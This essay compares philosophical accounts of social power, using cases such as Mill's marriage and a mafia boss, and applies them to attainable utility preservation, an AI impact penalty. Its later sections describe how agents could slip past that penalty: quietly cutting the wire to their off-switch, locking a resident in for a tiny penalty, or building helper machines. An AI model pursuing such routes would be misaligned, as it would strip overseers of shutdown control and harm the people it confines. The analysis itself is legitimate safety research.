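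Kolodny's replacement makes room for them:

*V has the capacity to effect O, with the assistance of X, thereby affecting patients Y.*

A patient here is someone whom the power affects. Kolodny's definition leaves out resistance, so it departs further from Weber's than Abizadeh's does. Kolodny also uses both "effect" and "affect", verbs that theorists often confuse but that are not interchangeable in the senses Abizadeh gives them.

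If social power were a capacity to *affect* what happens, rather than to *effect* it, and thereby to affect patients, the snoring hermit would exercise social power whenever he set off an avalanche, with the villagers as his patients. The almsgiver would have exercised it by getting robbed. The verb "effect" excludes both cases, because neither man favoured what happened or acted to bring it about.

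If we strengthen the second verb instead, the formula would have to say that V effects some change *in* the patients that V favours, since one cannot effect a person. Suppose a gardener rolls a boulder out of his vegetable bed and it comes to rest across his neighbour's path, so the neighbour can't get his cart out. The gardener wanted a clear bed and has no feelings about the cart. If the change in the neighbour had to be one the gardener favoured, he would count as exercising no social power simply because he didn't care.

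Effecting an outcome is the stronger requirement, because the agent has to be able to get something. Affecting people only requires that they end up worse off, better off or different as a result, whether or not he thought of them.

The word "thereby" links effecting an outcome to affecting a person. If the gardener's dog bites the postman while the gardener is moving the boulder, the gardener's power to clear his garden bed has not affected the postman.

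### Three cases

The gardener and the islander do the same thing with a stone. The third case is a parish council of five that votes four to one to close a footbridge, because the four want to save the cost of repairs. The dissenter lives on the far side of the village and never crosses the bridge. Most of the people who do cross it live in the next parish and have no vote.

| Who effects what | Abizadeh: who assists, and who resists? | Kolodny: who assists, and whom does it affect? |
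|---|---|---|
| The islander clears his potato patch | Nobody assists, nobody resists | Nobody assists, nobody is a patient |
| The gardener clears his vegetable bed while his neighbour is away | Nobody assists, nobody resists | Nobody assists, the neighbour is a patient |
| One of the four councillors gets the bridge closed | Three colleagues assist, the dissenter resists | Three colleagues assist, the people who used the bridge are patients |

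Kolodny's formula gives the right answer about the islander only if it requires at least one patient. Otherwise one could cross out Kolodny's phrases as easily as Abizadeh's. With that requirement, the islander has power but no social power, which is what most people would say.

The gardener is the clearest case against Abizadeh. Abizadeh's formula does not distinguish the gardener from the islander, since the neighbour was away and put up no resistance. As written, the formula gives both men social power, and if we forbid X and Y to be empty together, it gives it to neither. Kolodny's formula does distinguish them. Abizadeh could reply that a power is a capacity, and that the neighbour counts as resisting because he would have resisted if he had been at home. But suppose the neighbour is timid and would have stood at his window and said nothing. It would be odd if the gardener's power to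 block the path became less social the more he had intimidated his neighbour.

The councillor has social power on both accounts. Dahl's formula gives each of the four who voted to close a score of 0, because the other three votes were enough. Under Abizadeh's looser test for causes, each of the four still helped to cause the closure, since any three of them form a majority and each is a necessary member of three of the four possible trios. Each therefore has power together with the others. Kolodny can say this too, because he keeps the phrase about assistance.

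The formulas differ on who else they include. Abizadeh's includes the dissenter, who only lost an argument, but leaves out the people in the next parish unless they come and protest. Kolodny's includes those people, and it includes the dissenter only if the closure makes some difference to him. Kolodny's list is better for anyone who studies power to find out who has to live with it. It would also include the people of Gary, whether or not any of them complained about the smoke.

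Kolodny's formula has a problem of its own, because "affect" is such a weak verb that almost anything a person does near other people affects one of them. The almsgiver did not effect his own robbery, but he did effect the wallet's being in his hand, and this affected the thief. So he has social power with respect to having his wallet in his hand. The man with the dumbbells has social power too if the thump annoys the tenant below. These are small powers over small outcomes, and one could simply accept them. Or one could require that the difference to the patient be significant, which brings back the trouble that Lukes and White had with that word.

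An act may also affect someone only long after it is done. Suppose the islander dies, and a hundred years later a boat trying to land on the beach at night breaks up on the boulder he cleared from his potato patch. He has then affected the boat's crew. If they count as his patients, his power was social all along, though neither he nor anyone else alive at the time could have known it.

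## The husband and the mafia boss: is power over a person a power to get outcomes?

John Stuart Mill, who attacked the legal subjection of wives in *The Subjection of Women*, had legal power over his own wife and deplored it. Abizadeh uses the marriage to answer an objection to his welcome test, which says a person has power over an outcome if the outcome would follow from their favouring it. The objection is that Mill did not want this power, so a test that depends on what people favour might seem to imply that he didn't have it.

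The objection confuses wanting a power with wanting what one could get by using it. Under the Victorian law that governed Mill's marriage, for example, a husband could take his wife's earnings. If Mill had decided to take them, he would have got them, though he would have been ashamed to. His power over his wife consisted of many facts like this one. Abizadeh also points out that Mill could not release her from her legal position without a reform of the law, so he was powerless to give up his power. He could have promised never to use it, but she would still have depended on his keeping the promise.

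Lukes's 1974 definition has trouble with this marriage, since a husband like Mill may never exercise his power. In the definition's defense, he does still affect his wife, because she has to rely on his good character in a way that he doesn't have to rely on hers. But she has to rely on it only because of what he could do, so we can't explain this effect on her without first mentioning the outcomes open to him.

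Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, raise a different doubt, about people who hold offices. A judge's sentence takes effect because other people accept the rules of the court, and her own wishes should not affect it. So they think it misleading, at best, to describe her power as an ability to get what she wants. But the welcome test requires only that the sentence would have been different if she had favoured a different one. It does not require her to consult her wishes. If a higher court would promptly reverse any sentence she passed out of spite, she has less power than she seems to. Mill and the judge both owe their power to legal rules, and we can describe the power of each by listing the outcomes they could get.

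### What makes a power to do something a power over someone

Parietti's argument that power-over depends on power-to shows only that every power over a person includes a power to do something. But the power to prune one's own roses is a power to do something without being a power over anyone. A theorist who wants to reduce power-over to power-to still has to say what makes Mill's power a power over his wife.

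The simplest answer is that the outcomes matter to her. On this account, A has power over B if A controls issues in which B has a stake. The farmer with the rainmaking machine is a good test because she does nothing directly to anybody, since her machine works on clouds. Abizadeh cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) for this case. Suppose that hers is the only such machine in the valley and her neighbour's barley is dying of drought. She has given him no orders, but on a dry day she decides whether he has a harvest. She therefore has power over him, and she could make him mend her fences in return for rain.

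However, the machine can't stop rain. On a wet day she can still ensure rain, but a neighbour with hay to dry would not think she had any power over him, because she couldn't have kept his field dry. So to control an issue that matters to someone, one must be able to bring about either result.

The philosopher Pablo Gilabert includes this requirement in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, which defines power as the ability to determine voluntarily *whether* an outcome occurs. His full definition also includes a subject, S, which can be a thing, another person or the agent herself. The agent, A, has power over S to the extent that A can determine whether S "exists or behaves in such a way as to generate" the outcome. When S is another person, B, this means that A can get B "to be or to act" in ways that A intends.

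The words "to be" cover cases that Forst's account leaves out, because he holds that power works only through the reasons people act on. A dictator who throws a dissident into a cell has got him to be in prison, whatever the dissident thinks. Gilabert also argues that threats depend on this physical kind of power. The threat of prison can silence the dissident only if he believes the dictator can lock him up, and that ability is hard to describe except as a power.

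Outcomes in his sense can include social relations and the process that leads to a result, which is useful for describing a marriage. A husband might be able to get his wife's money, and he might also be able to get her to ask his permission before she spends it. Both are outcomes on this definition, and a description that mentioned only the money would leave out her having to ask, which she probably minds more.

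Dowding's terms are narrower. Lukes and Haglund quote him as defining "outcome power" as the ability to bring about outcomes, or help bring them about, and "social power" as the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure" of other people for that purpose. On this definition, social power is a means to outcomes that works through other people's incentives. The farmer uses outcome power when she makes it rain on her own field, and social power when she offers her neighbour rain if he mends the fences, because her offer changes his incentives.

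Dowding's definition excludes some plain cases of power over a person. A kidnapper who carries a sleeping man to a cellar gets the outcome he wants without changing anyone's incentives. He then has great power over the man, but under the definition he doesn't yet have social power over him. The case does count as power over a person under Gilabert's definition and under the account in terms of issues.

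### A killing that nobody ordered

The three accounts differ most over a man who does nothing. In Abizadeh's example, a mafia boss has henchmen who know his aims and act on them without instructions. A police officer is building a case against the boss. If the boss knew, he would want the officer dead, but his men find out first and kill the officer without telling him. They would try to bring about anything he might want.

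The boss's power seems to have had something to do with this death. As Abizadeh remarks, a mafioso who has to plead, cajole and bribe would envy him. Yet the boss did nothing, whereas the undercover officer who attracted the mugger at least had to take out his wallet. The boss had not even formed the particular wish that his men carried out.

Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, the power to get what one wants other than through one's intentional actions. Power that works through intentional actions is *agential*. He keeps the words "effect" and "exercise" for agential power, so in his terms the boss *elicits* the killing rather than effecting it. Elicitory power has to pass only the welcome test, but in both its forms. The outcome must suit the boss, and outcomes of this kind must also vary with what he wants.

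If power over a person is control of issues that matter to that person, then the boss has power over the officer, even though they may never have met. If the boss had been fond of the officer, his men would have known it and let the officer live. Gilabert's definition is harder to apply because the boss decided nothing voluntarily, though Gilabert says in a note that people may wield power unconsciously. The boss could also have saved the officer with a word if he had heard of the plan in time, so he had the power to determine the outcome, but it is less clear that he used it. On Dowding's definition, the boss may have a lot of social power, but he used none of it here because he did not deliberately change anyone's incentives.

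The men may have killed the officer because they feared what the boss would do to them if they let him be arrested, and their fear may come from things he did years ago. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions": people adjust to what they expect a powerful person to do. Abizadeh argues that the boss's past acts created the arrangement from which he benefits today, which is different from acting today. He adds that people can anticipate a reaction without any past acts to go on. A government may keep corporate taxes low because it knows that the owner of a giant corporation would otherwise move it abroad. It knows this from his position as an owner who wants profit, without any threat from him.

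Or perhaps the boss has a standing intention to punish failure. Abizadeh concedes that he would then have agential power, like the farmer who leaves her machine idle but watches the sky. But a boss can be the sort of man who would take revenge without having decided to. Abizadeh also argues that the boss's power can't consist in what he *would* do if his men let him down, because he would have the same hold over men who wrongly believed that he could take revenge.

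He then removes the revenge. One boss is a figurehead who couldn't punish anybody. His men carry out his wishes because their gang must follow a single person's wishes to hold together against its rivals. Another boss is old and bedridden, and his gang has wiped out its rivals. His men have served him for so long that they can't imagine their lives without it, so they continue. In both gangs, the officer dies if and only if the boss would want him dead.

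### Power or luck

Brian Barry distinguishes people who do well by exercising power from "passive beneficiaries" of what others do. According to Lukes and Haglund, he defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability.

Suppose the boss's men would kill the officer with probability 0.95 unasked and 0.97 on his order. His luck is 0.95 and his decisiveness is only 0.02. A lesser boss has men who wait for instructions, and they would kill the officer with probability 0.05 unasked and 0.85 on his order, so his decisiveness is 0.80. For this one killing, the lesser boss is forty times as decisive as the first.

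Barry can avoid saying that the lesser boss is more powerful because he doesn't equate power with being decisive on one occasion. He says a person has more power the wider the range of opposing preferences he can overcome. Dowding's measure has a similar effect, because it varies other people's preferences and keeps everything else the same. If the men preferred not to kill policemen, a boss who could take revenge would still get his way, so he counts as powerful. The old boss would not, so his contented old age is luck.

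That seems right about how secure the two bosses are, but wrong about whether the old boss has power. Revenge works only on men who would prefer to stay alive, and wages work only on men who want money. If we vary other people's preferences without limit, the boss who can take revenge has no power over his men either. Any hold over people depends on what they want or fear, and devoted men want to obey. Generals and prime ministers would also lose most of their power if nobody cared to follow them. Why the men obey makes no difference to the officer, who is in as much danger from the old boss as from the vengeful one for as long as their devotion lasts.

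A person can still benefit without having power. In Abizadeh's example, a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden. You welcome the water, but unless she did it to please you, or would have stopped if you had minded, you have had no power over anything. Regularly getting what you want is not enough either. A town's water supply gives me the clean water I want every day, but it would go on doing so if I came to prefer kombucha. In Barry's example, Mexico's interests might coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do. Mexico would then get what it wanted more often, and Barry would call it luckier but no more powerful.

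One person who counts as powerful under Abizadeh's own test probably belongs with Mexico. A man owns a small business and can't leave the area because of his family. Hundreds of other small owners could leave, and would if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low. The immobile owner gets the taxes he likes, although his wishes play no part in causing them. Abizadeh says this is power, because the taxes would follow his preferences if they changed. For example, if profits came to depend on well-educated workers, all the owners, including him, would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes to keep the others from leaving.

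But in this story everybody changes their mind together. If he alone became convinced that the town needs better schools and would gladly pay for them, the government would ignore him, because the owners who can leave would still want low taxes.

| Who gets what he wants | If only his own wishes changed, would the outcome change? | If the others no longer wanted to provide it, could he make them? |
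|---|---|---|
| The boss who can take revenge | Yes | Yes, as long as they fear him |
| The figurehead | Yes | No |
| The old boss | Yes | No |
| The owner who can't move away | No | No |

Barry and Dowding use something like the right-hand column. Abizadeh's test, whether outcomes vary with a person's preferences, is closer to the middle column, except that he lets other people's preferences change too. It seems better to hold those fixed, in which case the three bosses have power, though the vengeful one's is more secure, and the owner is lucky. Abizadeh himself suspects that nobody should resent a person whose power consists only in sharing other people's preferences.

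This also helps with a larger dispute over whether capitalists as a class have power or only luck. Dowding says they are "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. To tell luck from power, he would look at what happens when someone challenges their interests, since only the powerful can respond. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on it. They also object to the word "luck", which means chance or fate, because neither explains why the same people keep getting what they want. They think a comparison of Scandinavia with other countries suggests that political choices decide how much power owners have.

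An owner who can move his money has power by the test in the middle column, even if he never phones a minister, because politicians adjust when his wishes change. Dowding is right that an owner who cannot move his money is lucky rather than powerful. A theory of business power that calls all owners powerful, or all of them lucky, misses this difference.

### Who has to live with it

If the boss has power over the officer, the outcome-based account gets a hard case right. But it may still leave out some of what people care about when they talk about power over someone.

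One thing that a list of outcomes can leave out is who suffers. Suppose the boss wants the case against him to collapse, and his men could equally well kill the officer, burn the file or bribe a clerk. The outcome he wants is the same each time, so the list need not mention the officer, though we can include him by describing the outcome as his death. Gilabert's definition has a place for a subject, defined as the person or thing whose existence or behaviour generates the outcome. The henchmen and the officer both fit, since the case collapses when the officer ceases to exist. His children may lose more than anyone, but they generate nothing that the boss wants. Kolodny's formula for social power includes them as patients, because the killing affects them, and the account in terms of issues includes them because the boss controls whether they have a father.

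A single list of the outcomes a person can get also fails to show inequality. Mill could take his wife's earnings, but she could not take his. Hobbes, in the *Elements of Law*, treated the excess of one person's power over another's as power itself. A theorist who reduces power-over to power-to can describe the inequality by comparing the outcomes concerning her that he can get with the outcomes concerning him that she can get. This approach also allows for people to have equal power over each other, as when two neighbours each know of the other's tax fraud. Abizadeh mentions a norm by which people give up their seats to anyone in physical difficulty. Everyone in such a society has the power to get a seat when they need one, and has to stand up when somebody else does. So power over a person does not require inequality, though inequality was a large part of what was wrong with Victorian marriage.

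The patient's complaint is harder to put on a list. The wife in Mill's example could complain that she kept her earnings only because her husband let her. An adult who gambles and has asked his sister to keep his wages from him also cannot spend them unless she agrees. The husband and the sister can get very similar outcomes, but only the wife has a complaint, because she did not choose her position freely and cannot end it. We could add these facts to the description of each power, but we would still need a view about marriage and consent to know that they justify a complaint, and no definition of power provides that view.

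Defenders of the reduction reply that it isn't meant to. Parietti says a definition leaves open how important it is to study or oppose domination. Gilabert wants a broad definition so that people can argue about which kinds of power are acceptable without excluding one another's cases in advance. Dowding, in a later reply to his commentators, defends power as a simple notion that applies to different things in different contexts. On this view, the identity of the patient, the inequality and the complaint help us decide which powers matter, but they aren't part of the definition of power.

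This reply works if we only want to know what kind of thing Mill had, which was the capacity to get certain outcomes concerning his wife. It works less well when we ask how much power he had. Lukes and Haglund argue that I have more power overall than you if I can bring about more significant outcomes, and that the natural way to judge significance is by the effects on people's interests. Such judgements depend on values, so Lukes and Haglund conclude that no concept of power is neutral between moral and political views.

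Their conclusion may be too strong, since two people with very different politics can agree that the judge has the power to send the defendant to prison. But they are right about amounts of power. Dowding says that we identify a person's power by their resources, though the problem returns when we weigh one resource against another, such as a licence to sack clerks against a licence to evict tenants. Or suppose that Mill could choose the wallpaper and also take his wife's earnings. If we count outcomes, these powers are equal. Most people would say that the power to take her earnings was far greater, and to explain why, they would have to say what losing the money would do to her.

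## Attainable utility preservation: a penalty on changes in the AI's own abilities

Measuring what an AI system can do with a single number requires adding up abilities as different as Mill's power over the wallpaper and his power over his wife's earnings. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation (AUP). They choose a list of goals, work out how well the AI could do at each, and penalize it for any action that changes these figures. An agent's "attainable utility" for a goal is how well it could do at that goal from its present situation if it acted as well as possible.

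Attainable utility preservation was designed to limit the harm from mistakes in reward functions. Suppose the designers of a factory robot get its reward slightly wrong. If the robot goes to the wrong corner of the factory, they can correct the reward and little is lost. But if it smashes an expensive machine that it needs for its intended job, correcting the reward comes too late. So the robot should stay able to do the right job, even though nobody has yet written down what that job is.

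Turner and colleagues think this is possible because abilities tend to rise and fall together. A broken machine makes many kinds of widget harder to manufacture, and spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. A robot that stays able to pursue a varied list of goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one missing from the list.

### How the penalty works

The designer writes the main reward R, which may contain mistakes, and then a set of other rewards, R₁, R₂ and so on, which stand for the auxiliary goals. The AI is not supposed to pursue these. It only learns the Q-value of each action under each of these rewards. For an action *a* in a state *s*, with ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

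PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

The upright bars mean that only the size of each difference matters, and not whether the ability went up or down.

Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor has one auxiliary goal, watering the potted plant, and can do that from where it stands. If it does nothing now and waters the plant on its next move, the value for that goal is 0.9. If it steps forward and knocks the plant over, the value is 0, so the penalty is 0.9. If it steps aside, it needs one move to come back and another to water the plant, so the value is 0.81 and the penalty is 0.09.

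These numbers depend on arbitrary units. A designer could pay 100 instead of 1 for a watered plant without changing the goal, and the penalty would become a hundred times as large. AUP therefore divides it by everything the AI could attain after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + Q₂(s, ∅) + …

In the corridor the scale is 0.9, so the forward step has a scaled penalty of 1 and the step aside has one of 0.1. Finally, the designer chooses a weight λ for the penalty, and the AI maximises

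R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

With λ at 0, the AI maximises only its main reward. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks R might be. With λ at their usual setting of 0.67, the robot's penalty is 0.67 for the step that topples the plant and 0.067 for the step aside.

The harmless step also incurs a penalty, because it takes the robot away from the plant. When rewards shrink by a tenth with each step of delay, these penalties add up over a journey. In the experiments, agents that discounted future rewards steeply likewise incurred large penalties just for moving. In one test world, the agents did best when rewards shrank by only 0.4 per cent per step.

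### Compared with doing nothing

Measuring the impact of an AI's action requires choosing a baseline, the situation the action is compared with. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), research on side effects uses this baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of performance that the AI has to meet.

If the AI is penalized for every departure from the starting state, which is the most obvious baseline, it has a reason to prevent changes it doesn't cause. For example, it has a reason to stop a clock, because the hands move whether or not the AI does anything.

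One could instead measure the penalty against how things would have gone if the AI had never acted. Suppose a robot gets a reward for rescuing things that people have thrown away by mistake, and it takes a vase off a conveyor belt that leads to the rubbish. The vase would have been destroyed if the robot had never acted, so the robot keeps getting a penalty for as long as the vase exists. Once it has collected its reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

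AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which at every step compares acting now with doing nothing now. The robot is penalized once for the rescue and never for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly to leave people room to respond to what the AI has done.

The stepwise baseline also has faults. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat the example of a self-driving car approaching a bend. The car will crash if it does nothing, so the formula measures the impact of steering by comparing it with a crash. They also point out that undoing one's own effects is sometimes desirable. A robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries should close it again, but once the door is open, the stepwise baseline is a world where it stays open, so closing it counts as a departure from the baseline.

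### Why gains cost as much as losses

It seems odd to penalize the AI for becoming more able when the purpose is to keep it able to do the right job. Turner and colleagues raise this objection, and their answer concerns the people who have to correct the AI.

Suppose the AI predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. It cannot attain anything once it is off, so hiding in the factory would leave it much better able to achieve almost any goal than doing nothing would. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so hiding gets a large penalty. It would get none if the formula penalized only losses. The AI also gets a large penalty for switching itself off when nobody asked it to, because that would be a loss.

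They write that the AI must stay able to pursue the right objective and that "we also must remain able to implement the correction". So the formula is partly meant to preserve a human ability, although it includes only the AI's abilities. The same penalty applies to every other gain in the AI's abilities, such as when it collects tools or money. It is a separate question whether people are safer when an AI's abilities stay the same.

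The formula can also understate the effect of disabling an off-switch when the AI could still do so later. Suppose the AI will be shut down unless it disables its switch within two moves. After one idle move it could still disable the switch with the next, so under the formula, disabling it at once counts as a very small change. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each moment the AI is on, Turner and colleagues put the penalty at 1. If the formula instead compared disabling the switch with already being off, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. That is 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996.

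Their remedy is to look further ahead with a model of the world. They compare a future in which the AI takes the action and then does nothing for several moves with one in which it does nothing all along. If the action is disabling the off switch, the AI is still running in the first future and off in the second, so the penalty is large.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on five gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time or stays put. Each round lasted at most twenty moves. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the worlds and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. The researchers also kept a score that the agent did not observe, and subtracted 2 from it if the agent caused the side effect that the world was built to test.

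- **Crate.** The agent can push a crate out of its way into a corner, and nothing can get it out again.
- **Pacing person.** Somebody paces from side to side on the board. If the agent bumps into them, they disappear from it.
- **Off-switch.** The round ends after two moves unless the agent disables a switch. The best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and never reaches the goal.
- **Vase.** A vase is moving along a belt towards destruction. The agent should rescue it and not put it back.
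- **Delivery.** A pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not stop it on the way.

In each trial, the researchers generated thirty auxiliary goals by assigning each possible board state a random number between 0 and 1, so no goal was written specifically about crates or people. The agent learned over 6,000 rounds, moving at random for the first 4,000. The researchers also removed one design choice at a time to see what it contributed, and tested relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an AI only for making states harder to reach.

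| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, looking several moves ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, charging for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
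| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The arguments about design predict most of the failures. The version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, because staying on is a gain. The version without a model also disabled it, because it compared only one move with one moment of inaction. The version that measured change from the starting state stopped the pallet, and the version that measured change from a world without its own actions put the vase back on the belt.

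Five random goals were enough, though Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number if abilities did not rise and fall together. The weight λ mattered more, and when it was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal square ends the round, after which the agent can attain nothing, so the penalty before weighting equals the whole scale and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ is 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing.

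Each of these worlds has a few dozen states and one side effect that the researchers put there, so the table is better evidence about the design choices than about how AUP would do in larger worlds. The researchers expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains. If they are right, AUP's good results come mostly from those two choices, and much less from measuring abilities instead of reachable states.

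### How a person gets into the sum

Two of the five boards include a person, and the off-switch represents people who are not on the board. No term in the formula refers to any of these people, but a person can still change the penalty in three ways.

**The pacing person is protected because a person can be part of a state that some auxiliary goal rewards.** A state of the board is the whole arrangement, including where that person is. Once they disappear, the agent can never again reach a state with them in it. The random goals gave many of those states high rewards, so the agent's attainable values fall.

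The crate is protected in the same way, because wedging it in the corner makes every state in which it is somewhere else unreachable. In the sum, the person is equivalent to a crate that moves by itself. If bumping into them broke their arm but they kept pacing, the broken arm would add no penalty unless the designer's description of a state included it.

Similarly, in the delivery case, the agent lets the pallet through because stopping it would change what the agent can reach, compared with standing still. The agent would incur the same penalty for stopping the pallet if it were about to crush the person. An agent without any penalty also passes this test, because it has no reason to go near the pallet. The test can therefore only show whether a penalty gives an agent a reason to meddle, not whether AUP protects people.

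**The penalty can depend on people who help or hinder the AI.** None of the five worlds tests this, but it follows from the formula. Suppose a storekeeper gives the factory robot spare parts when it asks for them. This makes the robot better at every goal that needs parts, so if it does something that makes the storekeeper refuse to serve it, its attainable values fall and it is penalized. If a guard keeps the robot out of the paint shop and it gets the guard sacked, its attainable values rise and it is penalized for that too. So the penalty depends on what happens to people, but only as far as they are useful or inconvenient to the robot. If the robot could fetch the parts just as quickly by itself, it could drive the storekeeper to resign without changing its own abilities.

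Switching the AI off affects more of the sum than anything else a person does, because nearly every goal becomes unattainable at once. In the off-switch world, only a countdown represents the people who want the agent to stop. Their decision enters the formula as a large drop in what the agent could achieve, and an agent using the full version of AUP lets the shutdown happen.

But the penalty mainly applies when the robot prevents a shutdown that is already coming. Suppose the designers do not currently intend to switch the robot off, and it cuts the wire to the switch while nobody is looking. It would have stayed on anyway, so cutting the wire barely changes what it could attain, unless some auxiliary goal rewards states with an intact wire. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the designers have lost their power to stop the robot.

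### An invented example: the locked room

In this hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a robot shares a house with one resident. Its designers have given it three auxiliary goals: to mend the fence, to clear the gutters, and to have the resident free to leave her room. If the robot does nothing, it could attain 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 on these goals, respectively. It has three other actions available, one of which is to pick up a toolbox abandoned in the shed years ago.

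| Action | Fence | Gutters | Resident free | Penalty | What happens to the resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | Nothing |
| Lock her in and keep the key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.02 | She cannot leave |
| Lock her in and destroy the key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | She cannot leave |
| Take the abandoned toolbox | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Nothing |

The Q-value is 0.88 even though the resident is not free, because it measures what the robot could attain if it took up that goal from now on. With the key in hand, the robot could unlock the door on its next move, so it has lost only a moment, whereas without the key it could never let her out. The resident is equally confined in both cases, but the penalty without the key is forty-five times the penalty with it. The penalty for taking a toolbox that nobody wants is also thirty times the penalty for locking her in.

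The scale here is 1.9. With λ at 0.67, the robot's penalty is about 0.007 for locking the door and keeping the key, 0.32 for locking it and destroying the key, and 0.21 for taking the toolbox. If the resident keeps walking across wet floors and confining her is worth as little as 0.01 to the cleaning task, the robot locks her in.

A larger weight would not help much. If confining her were worth 0.05, the designers would have to raise λ to 4.75 to stop the robot. At that weight, the penalty for the toolbox would be 1.5, and a robot whose task ends when it finishes would never finish.

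The stepwise baseline makes her position worse. Once the door is locked, doing nothing means leaving it locked, so the robot can clean for the rest of the day without being penalized for the effect on her. Unlocking the door would be a change, so it would incur a small penalty.

The penalty for destroying the key also depends on the third goal being on the list. If the designers had listed only the fence and the gutters, there would have been no penalty. Random goals defined over complete states would have avoided this problem, as they did for the pacing person, but only because a complete state records where everybody is and which keys exist.

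### Which kind of power, and whose

For each goal, the formula measures how well the AI would do if it pursued that goal. This is close to the forward-looking form of Abizadeh's welcome test, which checks whether an outcome would occur if the agent favoured it. The robot's ability to mend a fence counts even though it has no interest in the fence, just as Mill had power over his wife's earnings although he never wanted them. The formula doesn't require a second person. It could be applied to the man who clears boulders on his island, and finding a lever would raise his attainable values.

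So AUP adopts the outcome tradition's analysis of power, as does Turner's later formal work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises that work as treating power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

AUP's penalty and Dahl's formula both subtract one term from another, but Dahl's terms are the probabilities that B will do something, while AUP's measure what A, the AI, could do itself. The penalty measures how much an action affects the AI's ability to effect outcomes. It doesn't depend on intention, so a robot that picks up a useful tool by mistake gets the same penalty as one that went looking for it.

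The abilities in the sum are all the AI's own. Naiff and Goel call measures of this kind "indexical" and describe a resulting loophole, which they take from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI that must not become more capable could build a second machine to do the work, or persuade a person to do it. If the AI can steer the helper, the helper's abilities are in effect its own, and the penalty counts them. If the helper simply pursues the AI's main goal and takes no further direction, the sum mostly leaves its abilities out. The helper must not change the AI's own prospects much when the AI creates it, but Naiff and Goel report that this condition is loose.

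The mafia boss whose men killed the police officer without an order had power of this sort. His men served his actual aims, but they would not have helped him pursue a random goal, such as rescuing vases, if they had never heard that he wanted it. An AI with followers like these could achieve a lot while its attainable utility for most auxiliary goals stayed about the same.

I think the penalty measures the robot's power about right in the locked-room case, though readers who prefer the relational tradition may disagree. Before the robot turned the key, it could already have locked the resident in whenever that suited its task. Turning the key used this power without adding to it, and destroying the key gave some of it up, since the robot could then no longer let her out. Both actions changed the resident's own power to leave the room, but the penalty's sum doesn't include that. Even a very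 accurate measure of the robot's power would give a small number for the locked door.

### Larger worlds, and what remains of the method in 2026

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended AUP from gridworlds to SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas. Any damage to patterns of green cells is a side effect, and the reward does not account for it. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each one a random number.

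Turner used a single auxiliary goal instead. The agent explored for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. He compared the AUP agent with one that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty. On the easiest task, the AUP agent caused 28 per cent as much damage as the unpenalised agent. On a task where new cells sprouted at random, it caused 39 per cent as much and earned 11 per cent more reward. On the other two tasks, it caused 63 per cent and about 75 per cent as much damage.

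An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did less damage than the AUP agent on those two tasks but earned less reward. On the task with sprouting cells, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned no reward.

This is better evidence than the gridworlds that the method can work at a larger scale. But SafeLife contains no people, and Turner says his approach neither assumes nor models another agent. A single compressed number may or may not depend on where a person is or whether they can leave the room. Turner also writes in his introduction that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

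Researchers still cite AUP in 2026, but they tend to borrow parts of it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of the original:

- It requires the optimal Q-function of every auxiliary goal. An agent can learn these by wandering around a small board, but it is hard to see how one would compute them for an assistant that writes software.
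- It gives the designer no principled way to choose λ so as to reach a given level of safety.
- It comes with no formal guarantee about how often things will go wrong.

Turner and colleagues suggested setting λ, the weight on the penalty, by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel reply that this works only if there is a stable range in which the AI is both useful and harmless, and if the designer can tell when the AI has left that range. The AI may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't.

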